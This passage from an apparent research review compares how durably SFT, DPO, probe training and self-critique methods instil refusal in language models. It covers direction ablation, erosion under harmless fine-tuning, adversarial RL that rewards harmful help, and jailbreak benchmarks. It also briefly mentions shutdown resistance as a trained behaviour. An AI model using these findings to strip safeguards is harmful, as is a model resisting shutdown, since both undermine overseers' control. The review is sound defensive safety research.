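Harmless data can weaken a model's safety even when it contains no unusual examples. In one test, Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. This lowered the rate of harmful answers from 83% for the 256-example Llama model to 54%, which is still a severe loss of safety.

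### Which refusals last longest

Stock refusals all look alike, which may make them easy to overwrite with further training as well as easy to remove by ablation. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a stock refusal is an outlier among the model's answers, because it is the same short text whatever the request and the pretrained model would rarely have written it in that context.

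In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt, or with a safe answer written for each prompt. The model learned both fixed texts almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also produced them on new harmful prompts. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning any arbitrary response to a trigger.

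The gradient sizes followed the same pattern. On four harmful prompts, the gradient at the output layer had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation, and 7.3 for the natural answers. The formula for the SFT push predicts roughly this ordering, since text to which the model already assigns a high probability produces a small gradient. But a small gradient doesn't by itself show that the learning will last.

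In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models by SFT on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The safe answers were fixed refusals, the matching chat model's usual answers, or answers that analysed why the request was harmful and responded accordingly. To test durability, they then trained every model on another 10,000 instructions, all harmless. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer before and after this further training. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the final rate of safe answers divided by the initial rate.

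| Model | Safe answers used in training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50% |
| | Chat model's usual answers | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68% |
| | Explained answers | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18% |
| | Chat model's usual answers | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33% |
| | Explained answers | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33% |
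| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35% |
| | Chat model's usual answers | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50% |
| | Explained answers | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61% |

In all three cases, the model trained on explained answers was the safest after further training, but it had also been the safest before. Explained answers kept the largest share of the initial safety in Llama, matched the usual answers in Mistral, and kept less than the usual answers in Qwen. The result for fixed refusals is firmer, since they kept the smallest share in all three. All nine models were trained with the same loss, so the difference must come from the answers.

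The amount of erosion can be misleading without the starting rate. Zhang and colleagues also trained a variant of Llama to return to a fixed refusal after the beginning of an unsafe answer. Its rate of harmful answers rose only 5 points during the later training, but it started at 77%, so the model had little safety to lose.

The explained answers were also much longer than the others, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of length, variety and relevance to the request. Training on explanations may also have a drawback. On a stricter test for usable harmful detail, 5.2% of answers from the Llama model trained on explanations failed, compared with 4.0% after training on fixed refusals and 3.3% after training on the usual answers.

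The advantage did carry over to another kind of further training. When the researchers trained two of the Llama models on school maths problems, the refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one with explained answers. This is one of the better comparisons in the study because the starting rates were fairly close.

With DPO, the choice of safe answers mattered less. Zhang and colleagues compared preference pairs from a public safety dataset with pairs selected from the model's own answers, in which the preferred answer was both safe and helpful. After DPO on the public pairs, a Mistral chat model gave almost no harmful answers, but further training on harmless data raised the rate of harmful answers to 75.4%. With the selected pairs, the rate rose to 71.3%. In the other two models, Vicuna and Alpaca, the final rate was also lower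 with the selected pairs, by about 2 to 3 points.

A smaller experiment on Alpaca kept the pool of candidate answers the same and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred one. The researchers ranked safe answers by perplexity, which is low for text that the original model considers likely. After further training, the model trained to prefer the most likely safe answers gave harmful answers to 58.6% of requests, compared with 65.8% for the model trained to prefer the least likely. The first model had started slightly less safe, giving harmful answers to 14.8% of requests before further training, compared with 12.9% for the second. This supports the idea that a model better retains answers close to its own way of writing, although the effect is modest.

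The SFT and DPO results are not a matched comparison, because the two parts of the study used different starting models and different data. Still, the Mistral chat model trained with DPO and the best Mistral model trained with SFT were about equally safe after further training, even though the DPO model had started out nearly perfectly safe and the SFT model had started with 10.5% harmful answers.

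### Training against probes

SFT and DPO both train on text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, describes a method that trains on activations instead. The resulting models strongly resisted ablation but lost their safety after further training on harmless data.

The researchers first fitted a probe to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. In its simplest form, the probe gives the activation $h$ at each token a score

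$$z(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

which is positive if the probe classifies the token as part of a harmful answer. The model then wrote its own answers to prompts, and training adjusted its weights to reduce

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + z(h)\big)$$

averaged over the tokens. A score of 2 costs 3, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. A KL penalty limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary instructions. The training contained no examples of refusals.

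This failed when the probe stayed fixed. The loss fell to zero, but the model continued to give harmful answers. Its activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. For example, if harmful answers score 3 and harmless ones −3, subtracting 5 from every score gives −2 and −8. The probe now classifies both as harmless, although they are as far apart as before.

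Harmful answers fell sharply when the researchers updated the probe after each step to track the changing activations. They tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear ones, and compared continuous updates with refitting the probes from scratch. They started from a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behavior they had removed by ablation, and from an early Mistral chat model that had never learned to refuse.

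The researchers then ran the two removal tests. The table shows Llama's scores, from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the model gave more specific and convincing answers to 40 harmful requests. The first two columns of scores come from the ablation test, and the last two come from a test in which the researchers used LoRA to train the models further on harmless conversations.

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation | Before harmless data | After harmless data |
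|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 16 probes, updated continuously | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 16 probes, refitted from scratch | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| One probe, refitted from scratch | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Meta's original chat model lost most of its safety when the researchers removed a direction, but hardly changed after further training on harmless data. The model trained against 16 continuously updated probes hardly changed when the direction was removed, but lost most of its safety after the further training. The same model's starting scores differ between the two tests, partly because the researchers used different versions of the judge. Differences of about 0.1 are therefore not meaningful, but the reversal between the two models is far too large to be explained this way.

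### Why the two kinds of robustness differ

The effect of ablation depends on how much of the refusal signal lies along the chosen direction. Further training changes the weights to fit the new data, so its effect depends on how strongly those changes weaken refusal and how much change refusal can withstand.

Suppose two models refuse whenever their total refusal signal is above 2. The first model's refusal is strong but localized, with a harmful request producing a signal of 10 along a single direction. Ablating that direction leaves nothing, so the model stops refusing. Harmless training that lowers the total by 3 leaves 7, so the model still refuses. The second model's refusal is weak but distributed, with the same request producing a signal of 1 along each of four directions. Ablating one direction leaves 3, so the model still refuses. After the same harmless training, the total is only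 1 and the model stops refusing.

The probe-trained models may not work like the second model, because their resistance to ablation may only reflect how the ablation was done. The procedure searched for directions whose removal left the fewest refusals, but these models almost never refuse explicitly. Asked how to make a bomb, one of them took "bomb" to mean "very tasty" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others produced broken text, or vague text that only looked like compliance. Since at most 1% of responses were refusals to begin with, removing a direction could barely lower the rate, which made it hard to identify the directions that mattered. A search for directions whose removal increased harmful compliance might have done more damage.

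The Llama models had also lost their refusal direction once, through ablation, before the probe training began. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Mistral model also resisted without having been ablated. Its score rose only from 0.05 to 0.12 with 16 continuously updated probes.

The probe-trained models' weakness under further training also has an untested explanation. Probe training made a small LoRA update to a model that complied with harmful requests, and the researchers suggest that more training could easily override that update. If so, the weakness might come from the update's small size rather than the use of probes. One test would be to restore refusal to the same ablated Llama with a LoRA update of equal size, trained by SFT or DPO, and then repeat the harmless training. The researchers trained DPO versions for other comparisons but did not put them through either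 removal test.

The original Llama chat model's score of 0.12 describes its response to only one kind of further training, and the model is not durable in general. Its score rose to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the further training included harmful conversations, while the model with 16 continuously updated probes ended slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.76. In tests by Guo and colleagues, harmless data removed most of a closely related Llama model's refusal when training updated all its weights, but not when it used LoRA.

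Researchers who claim that one training method makes refusal more robust than another need to specify the threat. Ablation requires access to the weights and an intention to remove refusal, while an ordinary customer might do harmless fine-tuning. Explained refusals resisted ablation in the study by Abu Shairah and colleagues, and similar answers held up somewhat better than fixed refusals under further training in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Explanations may help with both threats, but the two groups used different models and neither ran both tests.

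### Preference training as further training

DPO usually comes after SFT, so it is a form of further training that can weaken what SFT taught. Lu and colleagues measured this in OLMo-2 1B, using a standard set of general preference pairs that reward helpful answers and are not meant to change how the model treats harmful requests. Their baseline model's refusal rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, fell by 32.2 percentage points between the end of SFT and the end of DPO. The drop was 11.7 points on the most blatant requests and 51.9 points on a set designed to resemble harmless ones.

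This fits the earlier suggestion that DPO makes a model need a stronger signal before it refuses, which would also make refusal easier to ablate. Such a model would still refuse in obvious cases but comply in borderline ones, which is roughly the pattern here. But Lu and colleagues did not look at activations, so the link is only an inference.

They mainly wanted to know whether the last part of pretraining affects this loss. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 1B and trained each on a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens before SFT, about 1% of what the model had been trained on up to then. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six then went through identical SFT and DPO.

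After SFT, the safety-text and web-text models were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. After DPO, the safety-text model had lost 24.0 points of refusal, 8.2 fewer than the web-text model, a difference that no test of behaviour after SFT had revealed. The safety-text model also lost less refusal when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. It lost 6.1 points and the web-text model lost 16.9, although both learned the task equally well.

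Protection depended on both the content of the text and when the model was trained on it. Mathematical text and a second kind of web text gave no protection. Text about how AI systems should behave gave none overall, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. Synthetic educational text helped on some requests. When two models were trained on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, refusal fell much less in the one trained on the safety text last. This was true for every set of requests (on the most blatant ones, refusal fell by 2.6 points compared with 12.7).

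The protection shrank to about half a point when the 500 million tokens came at the end of a full pretraining run, where they made up about 0.01% of the total. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged harm rather than refusal found at most a weak difference between the two models. A general readiness to refuse therefore survived, but not necessarily better judgment about when to refuse. Even so, comparisons of SFT and DPO models with different pretraining require caution, because models with identical refusal rates after SFT may not keep them equally well under further training.

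The method of further training also affects how much safety it removes or restores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models to make them unsafe, then tried to make two of them safe again. They compared DPO, ORPO and four forms of SFT that train only a small number of weights. ORPO removed the most safety and was the only method that worked well for making Gemma 2 unsafe. DPO was generally the best at restoring safety, although it noticeably reduced Llama's general ability.

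Most methods had failed to make Gemma 2 unsafe. In those cases, further safety training with some methods made it less safe than before. These results concern methods for removing or restoring a disposition. They do not show which method should be used to instil one, since all four models already had their developers' safety training.

### Erasure or disconnection

When a model stops refusing after further training, that training may have erased what safety training had stored, or it may have left most of it in place but disconnected it from the output. Guo and colleagues argue for disconnection. They say the model still detects harmful requests, but its late layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

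Their most striking evidence is how easily refusal came back. After 100 harmless examples had removed it, training on just 10 safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Refusal also partly returned without retraining when the researchers started Llama's answers with an apology. Harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000.

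However, a model without safety training might behave in much the same way. Qi and colleagues found that a few opening words made a pretrained Llama model refuse almost everything, so the apology could come from pretraining alone. Fast relearning is ambiguous too, because Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues showed that models learn a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary sentence. If 10 examples would also teach a model to refuse for the first time, the quick recovery doesn't show whether any of the safety training survived.

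Guo and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of refusal and compliance tokens. After harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This is the best sign that some of the refusal signal remained and that a stronger compliance signal had overridden it.

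The other two measurements are less convincing. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the unsafe one restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. But a patch this late in the network would restore the output no matter where the damage had occurred.

The other measurement estimates how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. It uses the gradients of the log-probability of a written refusal $y_i$ to a harmful prompt $x_i$:

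$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The largest eigenvalue of $\hat{F}$ gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. For an MLP matrix in the last layer, it rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for the answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training disrupts refusal mainly in the late MLP blocks.

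However, these are the same gradients as in SFT, so they grow as a refusal becomes less likely. For a single token with probability $p$, $\hat{F}$ depends on the square of $1-p$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the square rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. A rise in sensitivity could therefore be a result of losing refusal rather than its cause. This doesn't explain why the middle layers became less sensitive during the same training, so the late layers may still play a special role.

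*Any-Depth Alignment* reports tests on Gemma-2-9B models after further training. One version had been trained to refuse even partway through an answer. After 50 steps on harmless instructions, its refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% when the researchers supplied the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. In the ordinary chat model, a linear probe on the activations still classified more than 99% of such answers as harmful after 1,000 steps. After training on harmful data, probes classified about 90% as harmful in the Gemma model and close to 100% in a Llama-2 model.

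These models could still represent harm after they had largely stopped refusing, but that ability may not have come from safety training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in the pretrained Llama-3-8B, the same as in their two safety-trained versions. The probe may have relied partly on differences in wording. Either way, the signal was present before safety training, so finding it later does not show that the effects of safety training survived.

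The two answers may partly describe the same event. If pretraining supplies both the recognition of harm and the ability to write a refusal, safety training mainly has to connect them. Further training that breaks the connection would then erase most of what safety training added but leave both abilities intact. That would explain why probes keep working and why refusal returns so quickly. It would also fit the small changes to MLP weights that Jain and colleagues found after safety training.

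Researchers could separate this from the survival of a dormant refusal mechanism by taking a model that has stopped refusing and one that never learned to, matching them on behaviour, and giving both the same few safety examples. If the first learned to refuse faster, it must have kept something from its safety training. The test is worth trying because Lu and colleagues found that their models carried traces of earlier safety text that became visible only under further training. Running it on models that had first learned to refuse through SFT, DPO or self-critique would also show whether the training method affects what remains.

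## Indirect evidence on self-critique training

No published study seems to have probed, patched or ablated a model trained with Constitutional AI alongside matched SFT and DPO models. This is the largest gap in the comparison of training methods. The closest evidence comes from related methods, and most of it is about behaviour.

Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, like a refusal rate, doesn't show how a model stores a disposition. A model could refuse kinds of requests it never saw in training and still depend on a single refusal direction.

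### Methods related to Constitutional AI

Three recent methods also use written principles but differ from Constitutional AI in ways that matter here. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) gives models personas, such as a sarcastic or a loving one. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) introduces SInternal, which trains models to judge whether their own answers are safe. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to draft an answer, criticise it against principles given in the prompt, and revise it.

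| Method | Who applies the principles during training | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The model itself, then a feedback model | Rewritten answers, then answers that a preference model scores highly |
| Open Character Training | A larger teacher model | The teacher's answers, then descriptions of its own character |
| SInternal | A stronger expert model | Critiques of its own answers |
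| Reflect-Reasoning | GPT-4.1 at first, then the model itself | A draft, a critique and a revised answer |

### How well trained characters hold up

Open Character Training starts from a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts in character, and the model in training answered the same prompts as it normally would. Maiya and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. Finally, they had the model write 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on these with SFT. They did this for 11 personas in three small open models.

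To test how firmly the models held their characters, the researchers told them to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. They used eight versions of this instruction on 500 prompts and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from the answer. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Personas set by activation steering persisted well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models had the highest average scores, and the full method did better than DPO alone. A judge also found the trained models' answers more coherent than steered answers in 78% to 94% of comparisons, and than prompted answers in 57% to 93%.

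In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained with DPO alone and 0.86 to 0.95 for those also trained on their own reflections.

These tests show that the effects of training outlast those of prompting, but they can't be used to rank training methods. An order to drop a role can override a system prompt because both are instructions in the same context, while a trained model has no such prompt to override. DPO had also pushed the models away from their usual manner, because it used their own ordinary answers as the rejected examples. Maiya and colleagues did not train a version by SFT on the same in-character answers. They also didn't include a control with 12,000 extra examples of ordinary in-character text, so the benefit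 of the last stage may come from more training rather than from self-reflection.

The classifier also responds mainly to how a reply is written. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all refused, each in its own style.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) put trained characters under more direct pressure. The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, a constitution of five rules, using synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the constitution. They then applied further reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rule against helping with harm. Halfway through, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of test requests and the character-trained models to 60%. By the end, the rates were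 about the same. Rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the loss of the rule further, but the character-trained models' rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay did not depend on that rule. More of the character survived in behaviour that the reward did not target. After reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on a different set of text tasks.

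The models had apparently retained their rules. Written reasoning that the rules did not cover the request preceded 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. This resembles the disconnection that Guo and colleagues proposed for refusal, but Khursheed and colleagues measured only behaviour and written reasoning, and used only one model of one size.

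### Training on critiques

Models can learn to give safe answers without getting better at recognising unsafe ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed this with STAR-1, a form of reasoning-augmented SFT. After the training, three reasoning models gave far fewer harmful answers, but when they judged whether an answer was safe, their F1 scores were 32 to 59 out of 100, below the 60 to 64 scored by random guessing.

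SInternal instead trains models to judge their own answers. Each model answered about 3,900 harmful and harmless prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote critiques of the answers, each ending in a verdict of safe or unsafe. Each model then learned to reproduce about 6,000 of these critiques through SFT. The models' F1 scores for judging rose to between 86 and 89. Their own answers also became safer, although they were not trained to write safe answers.

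The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under two unfamiliar attacks. Fortress disguises harmful requests as harmless ones, and H-CoT manipulates the model's reasoning. The last two columns show the results after reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers.

| Model | Training | Fortress | H-CoT | Fortress after RL | H-CoT after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 39.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 96 |
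| | STAR-1 | 33.2 | 98 | 17.0 | 98 |
| | SInternal | 22.6 | 92 | 11.0 | 64 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 51.2 | 100 | 14.8 | 94 |
| | STAR-1 | 26.2 | 100 | 4.8 | 78 |
| | SInternal | 18.6 | 94 | 2.8 | 38 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 52.6 | 100 | 12.2 | 96 |
| | STAR-1 | 28.2 | 100 | 7.8 | 98 |
| | SInternal | 19.2 | 90 | 5.2 | 62 |

SInternal did better than STAR-1 on both attacks in every model, and after reinforcement learning its lead on H-CoT grew to between 34 and 40 points. On direct harmful requests, it did as well as STAR-1 or slightly worse. Because the reinforcement learning rewarded safety, these results show that SInternal is a good starting point for more safety training, but not whether its effect would survive training on something else.

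The critiques seem to matter more than the verdicts. When the 14B model learned only the verdicts, it gave harmful answers on Fortress 46.8% of the time, not far below the untrained model's 52.6%. When it learned only the critiques, the rate was 18.8%, about the same as when it learned both. The loss was the same each time, so the difference came from the training text, although the model trained only on verdicts also had much less text to learn from. Models improved somewhat more when they criticised their own answers than when they criticised another model's. The Llama model's rate of harmful answers on Fortress was 18.6% after self-critique and 20.4% after criticising another model, and the smaller Qwen's rates were 22.6% and 27.4%.

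Some of the benefit comes from the reasoning the model writes before it answers. On adversarial prompts, the SInternal model's reasoning included a safety check 50.4% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the untrained model, and almost every answer that followed a check was safe. But the reported rates imply that training also made answers without a visible check safer, with about 58% of them safe compared with 17% for the untrained model. The SInternal model's predictions also diverged from the original's over a longer stretch of a harmful answer, which makes its alignment less shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. These results all measure output, and the study did not probe, patch or ablate the models.

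Reflect-Reasoning is further from the usual idea of storing a value, because each prompt supplies the principles and the model learns a procedure for applying them. Bell and colleagues first used SFT on examples in which GPT-4.1 had criticised and revised a model's drafts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded revisions for improving on the draft. They drew training principles from a pool of 125 and held out 16 others for testing. On the held-out principles, a judge preferred the trained models to the original models, given the same principles, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons when the original models were also prompted to criticise and revise.

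The researchers also trained one of the five models, Olmo-3-7B, with Constitutional AI. The next table shows how often the judge preferred Reflect-Reasoning to Constitutional AI.

| Principles tested | Constitutional AI model sees the principles | Constitutional AI model doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out general principles | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Finance | 59.0% | 78.8% |
| Medicine | 72.4% | 76.9% |

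This is a hard test for Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a fixed list of principles and doesn't teach it to follow new ones. In the last column, the model had no information about which principles the judge would apply. Reflect-Reasoning could also criticise and revise its draft before answering. The result therefore reflects how well each model adapts, not how firmly it holds a value. A model that gets its values from the prompt may even store less of them in its weights, apart from a habit of checking its answers.

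Reflect-Reasoning also reduced the share of refusals that gave no explanation or alternative from 18.1% to 7.5%, while the total number of refusals stayed about the same. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 7.5% both before and after training. The models evidently kept their existing refusal behaviour and learned to explain it more often.

One variant comes closer to self-critique because the original Tulu 3 8B model acted as the judge during reinforcement learning. The trained version won 89.2% of comparisons with the original, up from 78.2% after SFT alone. Training with a stronger judge raised the win rate to 94.7%. A model's own judgments can therefore improve its behaviour, but these results don't show that they change how it stores a disposition.

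### Truth probes on trained characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide the nearest measurement inside a network. They trained Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B to play 15 historical characters, once with SFT and once with Open Character Training. They used truth probes to test whether the models now represented the characters' false beliefs, such as the belief that light travels through an ether, as true. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

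| Measure | Llama, SFT | Llama, character training | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probe score for the character's false beliefs | 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.04 | 0.089 |
| False beliefs defended when challenged | 14.2% | 62.3% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| False beliefs used in later reasoning | 34.5% | 70.1% | 26.4% | 53.8% |

Character training changed behaviour much more than SFT did, but it moved the probe scores only slightly more. It may also have rotated the truth direction more than SFT did. In Llama, the direction's cosine similarity with the original averaged 0.40 after character training and 0.82 after SFT. Such a rotation would be notable, because Du and colleagues found that ordinary post-training left the truth direction almost unchanged.

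The internal results are less consistent than the behavioural ones. Elsewhere, the study gives a similarity of about 0.97 for SFT. It also describes Llama's 0.124 both as the rise and as the difference between false statements the character would have believed and ones it would have rejected. SFT scored 0.93 and character training 0.56 on what seems to be an uncalibrated version of that difference.

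The two recipes also differed in more than the use of a constitution. The SFT models learned from 300 in-character answers by Claude Sonnet 4. The character-trained models learned from a different teacher with a preference loss, and then from descriptions of themselves. Any of these differences could explain the results. Neither recipe had the models criticise and revise their answers.

Training without a constitution can also cause large internal changes. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, a kind of narrow training that can make a model broadly malicious. This raised the probe score by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. Training characters with the same recipe and the same amount of data changed the score less. The content of the training text can therefore greatly affect how far a model's representation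 of truth shifts.

### Whether self-critique should spread a disposition

The best argument that self-critique training should change how refusal is stored concerns wording. If self-revised refusals open in more varied ways than stock ones, the first-token account predicts that refusal will occupy more directions. Explained refusals resisted ablation better than ordinary ones, and fixed refusals, which Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues call outliers, held up worst under further training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) similarly suggests that teaching only explicit styles of refusal may concentrate safety in subspaces that are easy to steer.

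Training on reasons may also help. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares SFT on the reason for a behaviour with SFT on examples alone, using small models and three behaviours: a formatting rule, concern for animal welfare and resistance to being shut down. Training on the reason carried over better to new situations. The SInternal results without critiques suggest the same.

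A critique can also link a request to many concepts, such as privacy, fraud or a person's dignity. If self-critique training ties refusal to each of them, refusal might be harder to remove through further training, because weakening one or two of the links would leave the others working. But if all the concepts trigger refusal by activating one shared direction, ablating that direction would still remove it.

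The argument against a special effect is that self-critique training uses the same losses as ordinary SFT and RLHF. The critiques never become training targets, so any reasons must reach the model through the rewritten answers. SInternal is therefore limited evidence about Constitutional AI, because it trains on critiques, which Constitutional AI discards.

Giving reasons for rules does not always help, either. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of their constitution. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived most of the rules from a single value. Models trained on the three versions were about equally harmful after the opposing reinforcement learning. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and they cite earlier work in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret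 the rules.

The links between concepts may also exist before any value training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, using SFT for all 66 and DPO for 49. For each value they also computed a difference-in-means vector from answers that support the value and answers that oppose it. The pattern of similarities between the values' vectors was much the same across all eight combinations of base model and training method, with an average correlation of 0.84.

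This result suggests that SFT and DPO start from models in which values are related in similar ways. It probably isn't evidence that the two methods store values alike, because the vectors were meant to predict the effects of value training and so seem to describe the models before it. The best activation-based vectors had a correlation of 0.45 with how training on one value changed a model's adherence to others. If the effects of ordinary SFT and DPO already spread through existing relationships between values, self-critique may add few new ones.

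### The missing experiment

Researchers could test most of these arguments with existing tools. They would copy one pretrained model that seldom refuses and give every copy the same instruction training, with no examples about refusal. Liu and colleagues prepared their DPO models in a similar way, using a language model to remove every example relevant to the values they studied from a public instruction dataset.

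The model would then draft an answer to each harmful prompt, criticise it against written principles and revise it. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, the prompting method from which Reflect-Reasoning developed, showed that drafts and revisions of this kind can serve as fine-tuning data. A revision can be the target answer for SFT or the preferred answer for DPO, with the draft as the rejected one. Stock refusals to the same prompts would provide a second set of targets, which gives four versions of the model:

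| | Stock refusals | Self-revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supervised refusal tuning | First phase of Constitutional AI |
| DPO | Ordinary preference optimization | Preference optimization on self-revisions |

Comparing the rows would isolate the effect of the loss, and comparing the columns would isolate the effect of the text. A fifth copy would go through both phases of Constitutional AI. Two more controls would help explain any advantage of the self-revised answers. One would use the same revisions with a stock opening added, to test the effect of wording. The other would use revisions by a different model, to test whether it matters that the model criticised itself.

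The researchers should train all the copies with the same learning rate, number of steps and numerical precision. They should compare the copies at checkpoints where the refusal rates for harmful requests are equal and somewhat below 100%, and where the refusal rates for harmless requests also match. They should score answers for harmful content, because self-revised answers may seldom contain stock refusal phrases.

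Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose the refusal rate after ablation has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs. With three runs per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 8 points, so researchers could easily miss a real gap of 15 points. With ten runs per version, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points.

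The researchers would then run the same removal tests on every copy. They would ablate its refusal direction, estimated from several sets of prompts, and then several directions at once. Separately, they would train it further on harmless data, both by updating all weights and with LoRA. They would check general ability after each test, and use patching and weight comparisons to locate any difference.

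Researchers comparing training methods would have to choose probes carefully. *OSPD* (2026) describes a comparison of SFT, reinforcement learning and self-distillation that uses a probe to predict whether a model received a full or a brief description of its character. The paper treats higher accuracy as a sign that the model has internalised the character. But a model that already had the character in its weights might respond to both descriptions in the same way, which would lower the probe's accuracy.

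If varied wording protects refusal, both versions trained on self-revised answers should resist ablation better than those trained on stock refusals, and the advantage should shrink when every revision has a stock opening. If the loss matters more than the wording, the SFT and DPO versions should differ regardless of which text they were trained on. If only the version that went through both phases of Constitutional AI differs from the others, the most likely cause would be reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and the next step would be to repeat that phase with human preference labels instead of the model's.
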